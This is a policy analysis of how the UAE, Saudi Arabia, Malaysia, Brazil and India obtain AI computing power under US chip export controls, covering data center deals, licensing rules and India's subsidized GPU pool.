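Stargate UAE was not yet serving customers in early December 2026. Khazna, G42's data center company, had finished two buildings that will provide the first 200 megawatts, or 4 percent, of the planned campus. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the buildings were entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and machines. At about 2 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and networks, they could power roughly 100,000 GB300s. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna is also close to delivering a 100-megawatt data center in the emirate of Ajman.

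Most of the computing power already in use is therefore elsewhere. By late 2025, Microsoft's data centers in the UAE were running models from OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers. Amazon also runs a cloud region in the country, and the war hit it directly.

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's regional services were still disrupted six months later, according to the Reuters investigation *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). The sites in a region normally back each other up, but that protection weakens when an attacker hits two at once. The disruption also affected customers in other countries who rented this capacity.

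In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Reuters reported no damage to the campus.

The war has changed the design more than the schedule. Four of Reuters' sources said that the single campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The first phase would continue with added protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned, while the specifics remained under review. The first 200 megawatts were due online in 2026, and with commissioning starting only in December, any delay so far is probably a matter of months. The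 later phases are much less certain, and Reuters could not establish how much the new plan would raise their cost.

### Humain, the Saudi counterpart

Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, followed a similar path. In May 2025, Nvidia agreed to send it 18,000 GB300s, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain*. In November it received the same license as G42, for up to 35,000 GB300s under the same kind of security and reporting requirements. Humain has publicly pledged not to buy Huawei equipment. Saudi Arabia also promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Saudi agreements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the two approvals as one policy of "Compute Diplomacy" and as a regulatory precedent.

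The positions of the UAE and Saudi Arabia diverged in July 2026. Saudi Arabia stayed outside Country Group A:5, and Humain still needs licenses for its chips. Money cannot explain the whole difference, because both states are rich and both pledged hundreds of billions. The UAE had a two-year record under the Microsoft agreement, and BIS praised its part in the war. Warren's allegation, if true, would be a less flattering explanation. The public evidence does not show how much each factor mattered.

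Humain is also at an earlier stage. The Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah reported in September that Humain planned more than 6 gigawatts and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion a gigawatt, 6 gigawatts would cost about $180 billion. Humain said its plans were on schedule despite the war.

### A lasting place or borrowed capacity

Supporters of the Emirati strategy can point out that in eighteen months the UAE went from a cap of 50,000 H100s to no stated limit. American AI companies are short of power and building sites, and the UAE can supply both quickly. Once Microsoft has spent $10 billion on Emirati data centers and OpenAI relies on Stargate UAE, a president who wants to cut off the country will hear objections from some of the most powerful companies in the United States. G42's own chips would also keep working after a cutoff and could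 run open-weight models.

Energy is a less secure asset for the UAE than it looks. At full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The UAE would have to build that supply and pay to protect it from missiles.

The legal basis for the UAE's access is also weak. BIS issued the July rule without public comment and can amend it the same way. Warren's criticism suggests that a Democratic administration might well do so. G42's approval expires in April 2027 unless BIS acts. Data centers need new chips every few years to stay competitive. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes the Gulf as having placed a huge bet on Nvidia, so trouble at that one company can upset the Gulf's plans even if Washington remains friendly.

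The American-run share, four-fifths of the chips in the reported deal, is even more exposed because it would belong to companies that must obey US orders at once. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026, a data center in Abu Dhabi did not keep the model available to its users.

The UAE's $1.4 trillion investment pledge gives it leverage mainly while most of the money is still to come, because Washington then has a reason to keep the Emiratis happy. Money already invested in American data centers is under American jurisdiction, and the US government could freeze it in a dispute. If the UAE invests much less than it promised, which is quite possible given the size of the pledge, American officials will have grounds to reopen the chip terms.

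On balance, the UAE has obtained unusually good terms but little assurance of continued supply. G42's share is the most likely to survive a dispute, and its future depends on what BIS accepts as a "U.S. company".

### What a poorer state could copy

Most poor countries do not need the main concession the UAE won, which is permission to import advanced chips. Buyers in Kenya or India can already import them without a license but lack the money to pay for them, so copying the UAE's investment pledges to win permission would be a waste. These countries also cannot match the UAE's defense partnership or its spare land and gigawatts of spare power.

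A reserved share for local users is easier to copy. Suppose a country attracts a foreign data center of 10 megawatts, which would cost about $300 million at Stargate UAE's prices and hold around 5,000 chips. If the host gets a fifth of the capacity in exchange for land, a grid connection and fast permits, its universities and hospitals could use about 1,000 modern chips. The contract would have to guarantee access for local customers, which the Emirati documents address only vaguely. The share would also cost the operator money, so a host with little to offer might get less than a fifth or lose the project to a neighbor.

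Governments could also use the Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement as a model. Written security, data protection and customer checks, with regular audits, could reassure both the supplier and the host country's regulators. Microsoft and G42 could afford the lawyers and compliance staff, but smaller states might do better to write a shared version with their neighbors. G42 has also become a supplier in poorer countries, with a data center project in Kenya.

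A state with little to offer in exchange gains less from dropping Chinese suppliers. Washington and Microsoft cared about G42's Chinese ties because the company was about to receive advanced chips. A country that uses Huawei for its telephone network and wants a modest AI cluster could face a large bill for replacement equipment and get little in return.

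## Malaysia and Brazil: hosting data centers for foreign firms

Malaysia and Brazil took a more common approach than the United Arab Emirates, which negotiated its access to chips with Washington. The two countries offered foreign companies land, electricity and tax relief, and the companies brought their own chips. Both welcomed Chinese firms. In November 2026 BIS put both on its list of countries with a high risk of diversion, so a Malaysian or Brazilian company now needs a US license for chips that an American company in the same country can import without one.

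### Who owns and who rents Johor's data centers

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had very few data centers in 2019, when Singapore stopped approving new ones to save land and electricity. Singapore resumed approvals in 2022, but only for a small amount of capacity. By then operators had found that they could serve Singapore's banks and internet users from Johor, with cheaper land and power and almost no extra network delay.

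Malaysia's approved data center investment rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021 to RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, when it made up 43.9 percent of all approved investment (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The total for the first nine months, including cloud computing, was RM123.5 billion, or about $30 billion (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). If the two figures use the same definition, the third-quarter total was RM27.7 billion, about 40 percent below the average of the first two quarters. Approvals may have been slowing before the US rule, although one large project can change a quarter's total.

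Most of Malaysia's approved data center capacity has not been built yet. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, counts 117 data centers with a maximum demand of 23,500 megawatts, but Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) describes them as approved projects. Teoh puts current capacity at 1,400 megawatts, about 6 percent of that demand. Johor has more than 8,500 megawatts in the pipeline, according to *US chip crackdown drags Southeast Asia, Brazil into AI fight* (Gibson, 2026).

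Companies that use data centers in Johor often don't own the buildings. Microsoft and Google build data centers in Malaysia for their own use. Other companies build them to lease out, including Singapore's Princeton Digital Group, the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, and DayOne, a Singapore company that grew out of the Chinese operator GDS. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, is one of the largest tenants. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's capacity serves the Chinese market.

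US law helped create that demand. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers has applied worldwide since November 2023. Chinese firms could legally avoid it by renting computing power abroad, so part of the appeal of a Johor data center was that its owner was not Chinese.

The November rule closes most of that route. It allows Chinese customers about 200 GB300s at one data center, which need roughly 0.4 megawatts, while the industry estimates that Chinese demand in Malaysia would be around 700 megawatts. But much of that demand comes from video, shopping and storage, which either use no advanced chips or may qualify for the exemption for recommender systems. Mustaffa's industry sources therefore expect some data centers to avoid much of the damage.

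### The re-export permit and the Huawei announcement

Malaysia does not require a license to import AI chips, but on July 14, 2025, its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of US origin would need a permit and would have to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. Five months earlier, Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers that went to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips.

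The permit won Malaysia some credit in Washington. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Republican senator Tom Cotton (2025) praised Malaysian officials for cracking down, but also called the country a high-risk transshipment point. He wanted the United States to help Malaysia screen foreign investors for hidden Chinese owners, and to test chips there with software that detects diversion. Those chips could then clear customs faster.

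Export permits work best when officials know which chips were imported. Malaysia had no record of imports, which helps explain why Johari had to ask Washington in December 2026 for the names of the country's chip buyers. Without one, officials would find it hard to spot a smuggler who never applied for a permit.

Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching announced 3,000 Huawei Ascend servers on May 19, 2025, two months before the permit and six days after BIS's warning about Ascend chips. She said Malaysia would be the first country to run them on a national scale. Her office soon withdrew the remarks without explanation. The trade ministry then described the project as a private company's initiative that the government had neither developed nor endorsed.

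It is unclear whether the servers were ever a firm plan. But the retraction shows that Malaysia had little ability to use Huawei as leverage, because its data center industry depended on American processors and even an announcement could put that supply at risk.

### Megaspeed and the companies that housed it

Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the center of the Nvidia scandal, had operations and landlords in Malaysia. It was also building a large data center at Kota Tinggi in Johor. A photograph in Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026) shows the site under construction in October. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes the business as filling data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and selling the computing power to Chinese technology companies.

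That rental business is different from diversion, in which the chips themselves go to people who aren't allowed to have them. On November 24 the US government put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist over the risk of diversion. Three of the entities are listed under Malaysia, including Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's local arm. Megaspeed says it complies with US law and welcomes scrutiny.

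Malaysia's government seems to have known much less about Megaspeed than Nvidia did. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Seventeen months later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia had received no formal request about the company from either Singapore or the United States. Singapore, which had also investigated Megaspeed in 2025, complained that U.S. authorities had given it little information or help.

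Johari at first said there was no credible evidence against Speedmatrix. He said he could not see which law would allow an investigation if the company had bought the chips for its own data centers (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). The next day, his ministry clarified that its visits to sites where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine and had not cleared anyone. Johari may well have been right about the law, since Malaysia had no rule against renting computing power to Chinese customers.

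YTL Power, the parent of YTL's data center business, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week the scandal broke, because investors did not know how much of its capacity Megaspeed rented. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centers had stopped, possibly for up to six months. After the blacklisting, the government told operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven entities. Landlords that comply lose the rent and may be left with the tenant's servers, and transferring those to a new user could require a US license.

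### TikTok's data center at Pecém

Brazil's best-known case is at Pecém, a port and industrial zone in the northeastern state of Ceará. Pecém is close to Fortaleza, where many of the submarine cables linking South America to other continents come ashore. In December 2025, TikTok announced that it would invest more than R$200 billion (about $37 billion) in a data center there. Its partners are Omnia, a data center company owned by the Brazilian investment firm Patria, and Casa dos Ventos, a wind power developer. The first phase would have about 200 megawatts of computing equipment and open in 2027.

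As in Johor, local companies supply the building and power while a Chinese-owned company needs the computing. The site is in an export processing zone, where companies that sell mainly abroad pay less tax. Leaders of the Anacé, an Indigenous people who live nearby, have protested that the authorities licensed the project without properly consulting them.

Brazil also designed a wider tax break called Redata. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva introduced it in September 2025 through a provisional measure, which takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress confirms it. It suspended several federal taxes on data center equipment, including import duty on machines with no Brazilian equivalent. In return, operators had to:

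- offer 10 percent of their capacity to the domestic market;
- invest 2 percent of the value of their purchases in Brazilian research and development;
- use clean electricity and very little water.

The first two requirements were a fifth lower in poorer regions, including the northeast. The measure lapsed in February 2026, after the lower house had passed a replacement bill but before the Senate voted on it. Projects in an export zone can get tax relief separately, so even a permanent Redata would not necessarily reserve any of Pecém's capacity for Brazilians.

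### Brazil's supercomputer and government cloud

Brazil also wants public computing power. Its national AI plan, published in July 2024, budgets R$23 billion (about $4 billion) through 2028 for computing, research, training and public services. TikTok's announced investment in one site is almost nine times as large, though the two figures cover different periods and the plan pays for much more than hardware.

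Brazil's plan calls for a supercomputer among the five most powerful in the world. Microsoft's Eagle, which ranked third when the plan came out, has 14,400 H100s. Brazil's main public research supercomputer, Santos Dumont in Petrópolis, was upgraded in 2025 but has only a few hundred modern accelerators. Since November, anyone selling advanced American chips for a successor has needed a U.S. license, because the buyer would be a Brazilian public laboratory.

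Brazil's government cloud also depends on foreign firms. Serpro and Dataprev, two federal technology companies, keep government data in their own data centers in Brazil but use cloud technology from foreign suppliers, including Amazon, Oracle and China's Huawei. The state controls the buildings and staff but still needs the suppliers for software updates and new equipment. Having several suppliers makes a complete cutoff less likely.

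Brazil's government could have to choose between owning AI chips and getting them quickly. Serpro would need an export license to buy a rack of advanced chips, but the exemption for American companies would probably apply if Amazon owned the same rack and operated it inside Serpro's building.

### Why Brazil is on the list

BIS says it listed all five countries because of diversion, but the public evidence concerns Southeast Asia. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not explain why Brazil was included and calls Pecém the most likely reason, though that explanation is conjecture.

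It is plausible that BIS listed Brazil because of the Pecém data center, since ByteDance is the largest Chinese technology company with a project of this kind in the country. But BIS did not need to list all of Brazil to control Pecém. Chips sold to ByteDance already required a license. Chips sold to Omnia for ByteDance's use would come under the new worldwide control on data centers with large Chinese customers, unless the chips served only TikTok's recommendations. Listing Brazil mostly adds a burden for buyers who have nothing to do with TikTok.

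BIS may have worried that licensing individual projects would be too easy to evade, or it may have had other companies in mind, such as Huawei and Tencent, which both have cloud regions in São Paulo. If the concern is a single project, Brazil could offer Washington assurances about that project and ask to leave the list. A general suspicion of Brazilian buyers would be much harder to address. BIS has not published its reason, so Brazil cannot know which concern it faces.

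### What the exemption for American companies does

The exemption depends on where a company is headquartered, so neighboring data centers in Johor can face different rules. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who ships chips to an American company's data center there must report to BIS.

| Buyer in Malaysia or Brazil | License for advanced chips? |
|---|---|
| American cloud company, for its own data center | No, if the shipper reports to BIS |
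| American cloud company that leases a hall from a local owner | No, on the same terms |
| Local university, hospital or cloud company | Yes |
| Any company whose data center exceeds the limit for Chinese customers | Yes |
| Chinese-owned company | Yes |

Suppose a university in Johor wants 64 H100s, in eight servers, for medical research. The abandoned 2025 rule's allowance for small orders would easily have covered them. Morrison Foerster lists several license exceptions among the provisions BIS has removed, and BIS mentions no allowance for small orders in its summary of the new rule. The university's supplier would apparently have to apply for a license, answer questions about the end users, and wait, perhaps for longer than the 90-day target.

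A large bank can wait out that delay and hire a lawyer, but a university with a one-year grant may rent from an American cloud company instead. Renting could be the better choice for a short project, since the university gets newer chips without paying for a building or technicians. But the university may rent because of the license even when owning the machines would be cheaper over five years.

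Local cloud companies have a harder time because they borrow money to buy chips and repay it from rentals, so lenders want to know when the chips will arrive. One investment banker told Teoh that without GPUs, "you can't even offer any compute." American competitors can promise a delivery date, but Malaysian companies can only say they will apply for a license. Malaysia's 2026 budget set aside RM2 billion for a national AI cloud, which would now take longer to equip because it would be Malaysian-owned.

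Under the rule, it is safer for local firms to act as landlords, leasing land, buildings and power connections to Microsoft or Google, whose chips need no license. The local firms earn rent, but the American tenant sets the prices and decides who may use the machines. The exemption also gives a local cloud company a reason to sell itself to an American buyer, because its chips would then qualify. G42 in Abu Dhabi is under similar pressure to become an American company.

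An American company with large government contracts is easier for BIS to question and has a lot to lose from smuggling. But the distinction pushes users toward the form of access that the US government can withdraw fastest. BIS could reasonably exempt small purchases by universities and hospitals, which carry little risk, since 64 H100s are less than a tenth of the amount it tolerates for Chinese customers at a single data center.

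### How Malaysia and Brazil responded

Two days after BIS released the rule, Johari said that data center operators in Malaysia should follow it (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026), and that the government would notify the 117 projects once Washington formally explained its requirements. A deputy minister then announced a review of past chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs officers (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

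Anwar's position is less clear. On December 1 he told parliament that American companies could be required to send the chips they produce in Malaysia only to the United States, but that he would refuse conditions that stopped Chinese or other companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times). He had told Trump the same at a meeting in Manila. The November rule mainly controls chips that enter data centers and does not require American factories in Malaysia to export only to the United States, so Anwar was either describing a separate demand from trade talks or confusing that demand with the rule. His statement leaves open what Malaysia would accept for a Chinese company that rents computing power in Johor.

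Compliance may not be enough. On November 20 Trump said, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", because China would take them all. He promised "tremendous penalties" but gave no details and admitted he had not briefed his officials. Taken literally, his statement would end the exemption for American companies and most of the administration's export program. Congress was also considering further export controls for the annual defense bill, according to Wen's *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (2026).

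Brazil has said much less. Gibson reports only that the country is monitoring developments. Brazil has less running capacity at stake than Malaysia and no equivalent of the Megaspeed case, so it loses little by waiting for now. Singapore defended its reputation at once and began talks about "trusted access" for its own companies. If those talks produce an exemption for Singaporean buyers, Malaysia and Brazil will be able to cite it as a precedent, but they will also face a competitor with an advantage.

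### Taxes and jobs against electricity and water

Much of the money invested in a data center never enters the host country's economy, though governments often present the total as the gain. Hardware makes up most of the cost, and Malaysia and Brazil import the chips. The local share is mainly land, construction, power equipment and later rent, taxes and wages. Construction can employ thousands of people for a few years, but a finished data center seldom needs more than a few hundred workers. Tax relief reduces the gain further. Brazil had expected Redata to cost it about R$5.2 billion (roughly $1 billion) in 2026.

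Electricity is the largest local cost. Malaysia's approved projects have a combined maximum demand of 23,500 megawatts, more than the record peak of about 20,000 megawatts for the entire national grid on the Malay Peninsula. Developers will not build all of it, which creates a different risk. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators sign contracts for far more power than they currently need, to lock in the price, and may reserve half of it for Chinese clients. He thought the new rules might prevent up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia from ever appearing.

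If he is right, utilities could build power plants and lines for customers who do not come. The contracts penalize unused power, but he said the expected profit could outweigh the penalties. Unless the penalties cover the utility's full costs, households and other businesses would pay the difference through their bills. He is a single anonymous source, and the bankers are less pessimistic, expecting project delays of about six months. A government can still protect itself by asking for larger deposits before it expands the grid.

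Water use depends on the cooling system. Redata allowed at most 0.05 liters per kilowatt-hour, or about 240,000 liters a day for a 200-megawatt data center running at full power. A data center of that size that cools by evaporating water can use nearly 2 liters per kilowatt-hour, or around 9 million liters a day. Closed systems avoid most of this water use but usually consume more electricity. Johor has problems with both water and electricity use, and its officials stopped approving the designs that use the most water in late 2025.

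### Computing time and records as conditions

A host country can write a condition into its tax law that reserves a share of data center capacity for domestic use, as Brazil did with Redata. In a 200-megawatt data center, the 8 percent requirement for the northeast would cover 16 megawatts. At 2 kilowatts a chip, that is enough for about 8,000 GB300s, far more than Brazil's public laboratories have. But Redata required operators only to offer the capacity to the domestic market, presumably at commercial prices, so a university without money would gain nothing. Machines set up to recommend videos are also not automatically available for research.

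The contract therefore has to name the type and number of chips, the price and the users. Hosts should also settle who owns the reserved chips. Chips owned by an American tenant can arrive without a license but are subject to American orders, while chips owned by the university need a license, but the university would still have them after a dispute.

Malaysia is now trying to obtain records. Johari said in November that he was considering a law to monitor data centers, and that applicants would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs. That would fill the gap in the import records, but the government still would not know who rents the machines. Nvidia already asks its cloud partners for some customer information and limits their Chinese business to 49 percent, so it can learn more about tenants in Johor than the Malaysian government can.

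The Malaysian government could ask data center operators for the ownership information they already collect. The November rule requires operators to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, so sharing the results would add little work. Customers might object on grounds of confidentiality, and the government would have to protect the files. It would also need staff who could use them, because a list of company names is not enough to identify which tenants are fronts.

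The best time to set these conditions is before the government grants land, permits and a grid connection. Johor's approval committee reported in late 2024 that it had rejected almost 30 percent of applications, so the state can refuse projects without driving all the investors away. Its bargaining position is probably weaker now, because the November rule removes many of the Chinese customers who had given it a second source of demand. American companies still need power and sites close to Singapore, but they can also look elsewhere. A host that asks for both free computing time and detailed records may have to give up one to get the other.

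## India: a subsidized public pool of chips

India's government pays part of the bill when startups, universities and public agencies rent AI chips from private Indian companies. This program, the IndiaAI Mission, began in March 2024 with a five-year budget of Rs 103.7 billion (about $1.2 billion). Two years later the companies had committed 38,231 GPUs to it, almost four times the original target, according to a minister's answer to parliament reported by IANS (2026). Customers were using only about a fifth of them.

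### From a company's bid to a researcher's chip

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) asks companies to bid a price per hour for each type of chip, and the lowest bid sets the price for that type. The lowest bidder joins the pool first, and others may join if they match its price, according to NeGD (2025), a government agency for digital services.

Nineteen companies applied in the first round and ten qualified. They offered 18,693 GPUs and had already installed 14,461 of them, according to a written answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. The government could therefore start the program without building anything, though at first it was mostly subsidizing chips that India already had.

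The state pays up to 40 percent of the price, and the user pays the supplier the rest. The table uses the lowest bids for one chip on demand listed in MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), converted at Rs 85 to the dollar.

| Chip and year of release | Lowest bid per hour | User's price after a 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 (2023) | Rs 45 | Rs 27 ($0.32) |
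| Intel Gaudi 2 (2022) | Rs 58 | Rs 35 ($0.41) |
| Nvidia A100, 80 GB (2020) | Rs 136 | Rs 82 ($0.96) |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | Rs 153 | Rs 92 ($1.08) |
| AMD MI300X (2023) | Rs 168 | Rs 101 ($1.19) |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | Rs 323 | Rs 194 ($2.28) |

The government usually quotes an average of Rs 65 an hour, about 76 cents. That average includes small chips such as the L4, so the H100 price is a better basis for comparison. MeitY put the price of computing for foreign models at $2.30 to $3 an hour in 2025, according to Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models*. An Indian researcher could rent an H100 for less than half that price.

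To use the pool, applicants must meet the criteria in IndiaAI's *Are You Eligible?* A researcher needs an h-index of 5 (five papers with at least five citations each), 150 total citations, or a paper in a fairly prominent journal. A startup needs official recognition, experience in AI, and either Rs 5 million (about $59,000) in annual revenue or Rs 10 million in funding. Students and public agencies have their own rules.

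The applicant then submits a project proposal and a list of the chips it wants. IndiaAI automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight H100s for 26 days. A committee decides on larger requests, which can be submitted from the 1st to the 25th of each month. It publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next month, so an answer takes two to six weeks. Approval lapses if the user does not start within 30 days.

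Companies that build large models from scratch get better terms. The state pays all of their computing costs, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

### What 38,000 chips add up to

Running nonstop, 38,000 chips could supply about 333 million GPU-hours a year. The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million, so in theory the pool could repeat it almost 120 times a year. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, took about 31 million, less than a tenth of the pool's annual capacity. But a leading laboratory that runs 100,000 chips for 100 days uses 240 million GPU-hours, which would take India's whole pool more than eight months to supply.

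No single project could use the pool that way. Training a large model takes thousands of chips on one fast network, and these chips belong to 15 companies with data centers in at least six cities. Many are also weaker than an H100. The biggest reported allotment is 4,096 H100s for Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup, at a cost of Rs 2.47 billion ($29 million). At the monthly bid price, that pays for about six months, or 18 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek used a sixth of that for V3's final training run, so Sarvam had enough to train a large model.

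At MeitY's foreign price, 333 million GPU-hours would cost between $770 million and $1 billion. Smaller American clouds charged roughly the same hourly price for H100s in 2025, and the hyperscalers generally charged more. At the average Indian bid of Rs 115 per GPU-hour, given in a later answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the total would be about $450 million. This comparison somewhat overstates India's price advantage, because the Indian average includes weaker chips.

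The government could not have afforded a fully used pool, since its 40 percent share would have come to about Rs 15.3 billion a year. Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology found that the whole mission got Rs 10 billion for 2026–27, half of what MeitY had asked for. By the end of 2025, 22 months after its launch, the mission had spent Rs 2.76 billion, less than 3 percent of its five-year budget.

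### Who uses the pool, and why so much is idle

The official count includes chips that companies have offered but not yet installed, so the 333 million GPU-hours are an upper limit. By mid-2025 companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs in the first two rounds, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*.

Even the installed chips have had few customers. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) put use at a fifth in March and attributed this to slow installation and allocation and to customers' lack of money. According to an Economic Times report cited by the website veda.ng, a letter from IndiaAI to its suppliers listed 33,099 GPUs as committed, 12,638 as assigned and 7,418 as in use. In October a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake".

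In March 2026, government bodies had 78 of the 190 approved projects, startups and small firms had 76, and academic researchers had 27. By August there were 237 projects with a combined 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is under 3 percent of what the pool could theoretically supply in a year. The total seems to leave out the model builders, since Sarvam's allotment alone is about twice as large.

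Most of the subsidy money has probably also gone to the few companies building large models, even though the program is meant to widen access. In May 2026, IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* listed a total of Rs 13.3 billion in allocated subsidies. Even if the state had paid the full H100 price for all 9.3 million hours, it would have spent only Rs 1.4 billion.

Two weeks after the official's remark, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported complaints from AI companies that they could not get enough chips, memory and power. The remark and the complaints can both be true if the pool's chips or terms do not suit the companies that need computing. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant interviewed in Singh's *India's AI compute race* (2026), said that more than 60 percent of startups asking for access wanted it for inference. A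 startup that runs a chatbot needs chips every day for years, but Kate complained of short contracts and a seven-day limit on leases. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads the research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that much of the hardware suited inference better than training large models, and that reliable service was still a problem.

The government has responded by guaranteeing demand. In the latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, it will buy five years of computing time in advance and distribute that time itself, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). At the average bid so far, that would cost about Rs 50 billion, or Rs 10 billion a year, as much as the whole mission received for 2026–27. Newer chips would cost more. The guarantee helps companies borrow money to buy chips, but taxpayers will now pay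 the full price for any chips that stay idle, when previously they would have paid nothing.

Officials also want suppliers to sell spare computing time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial prices. This is a sensible use of idle machines, but suppliers will have to check who rents them, because the US limit on Chinese customers applies in India too.

### The models built on it

MeitY received more than 500 proposals for Indian models and chose 12 in the first two phases. By August 2026 it had chosen 20 in total: 12 large multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) and eight small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property.

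Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (weights), a rough guide to their size. The larger model is fairly close to the 120 billion parameters that MeitY announced for a Sarvam model in April 2025. BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has released models for several Indian languages. Gnani AI has a model that listens and answers in speech, and Avataar AI has one that generates video.

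The main claim about quality is that some of these models beat leading foreign ones on regional benchmarks, especially in understanding documents (Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*). That is plausible, because training on Indian scripts and paperwork helps a model read them. But such results are weak evidence of ability in coding or scientific reasoning, where a 105-billion-parameter model trained on 4,096 chips would probably be well behind the best American models.

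In November 2026, Sarvam said it would also run open-weight models for customers, including several from China. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan consider it legitimate to question a subsidized company building a business on foreign models, but they blame government policy more than Sarvam. Customers want the best model for the price, and a company that offers only its own may not survive. Still, Sarvam's decision suggests that it does not expect its own models to be enough.

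In June, Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the government may take a small stake in Sarvam in return for computing time. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, 1 to 2 percent would be worth $15 million to $30 million, roughly half to all of the company's computing bill. This seems better than a plain grant, because the public may get something back.

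### What India still gets from abroad

American companies designed every chip in the table. In Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, the government acknowledges that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". India is building semiconductor plants, but its most advanced one, a joint project of Tata and the Taiwanese company PSMC, will make chips several generations behind those in a GPU. The pool's installed chips would keep working in a dispute, and the companies that run them are mostly Indian, so India depends on foreign companies mainly for repairs and replacements.

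Amazon's and Google's chips are a less obvious exception. The 2025 price list includes Trainium and Inferentia2, which Amazon makes for its own cloud, under Amazon's product names. The Indian company that won the bid is probably reselling time on Amazon's machines. The pool also has 1,050 of Google's TPUs, which run mainly in Google's own cloud. A customer using these chips could lose access as fast as any other cloud customer.

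US cloud companies are investing far more than the Indian government. PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026), from the government's press office, lists investments of Rs 2.9 trillion (about $35 billion) from Amazon by 2030, Rs 1.5 trillion from Microsoft and Rs 1.25 trillion from Google. These total 54 times the mission's budget, though the money covers much more than AI chips. Google's investment is for a 1-gigawatt site at Visakhapatnam on the east coast, which would double India's data center capacity of early 2026.

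People in India also mostly use foreign models. About 100 million Indians used ChatGPT each week in February 2026, and India is OpenAI's second-largest market, according to ORF (2026), a think tank. The subsidized pool protects these users from a cutoff only if Indian companies can offer a good enough alternative.

India has good legal access to chips for now. A February 2026 joint statement with Washington promised more trade in technology, including GPUs, but set no quantities and gave India no special right to buy. Indian companies can import H100s without a license because of the November 2026 rule, which treats Kenya the same way. The rule is still a big improvement on the abandoned national cap of about 22,000 B200s over three years. Earlier in 2026, MeitY wanted to add 25,000 GPUs, mostly B200s, to the pool, according to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026).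 That plan alone could have used up the cap.

### Is a public pool worth it?

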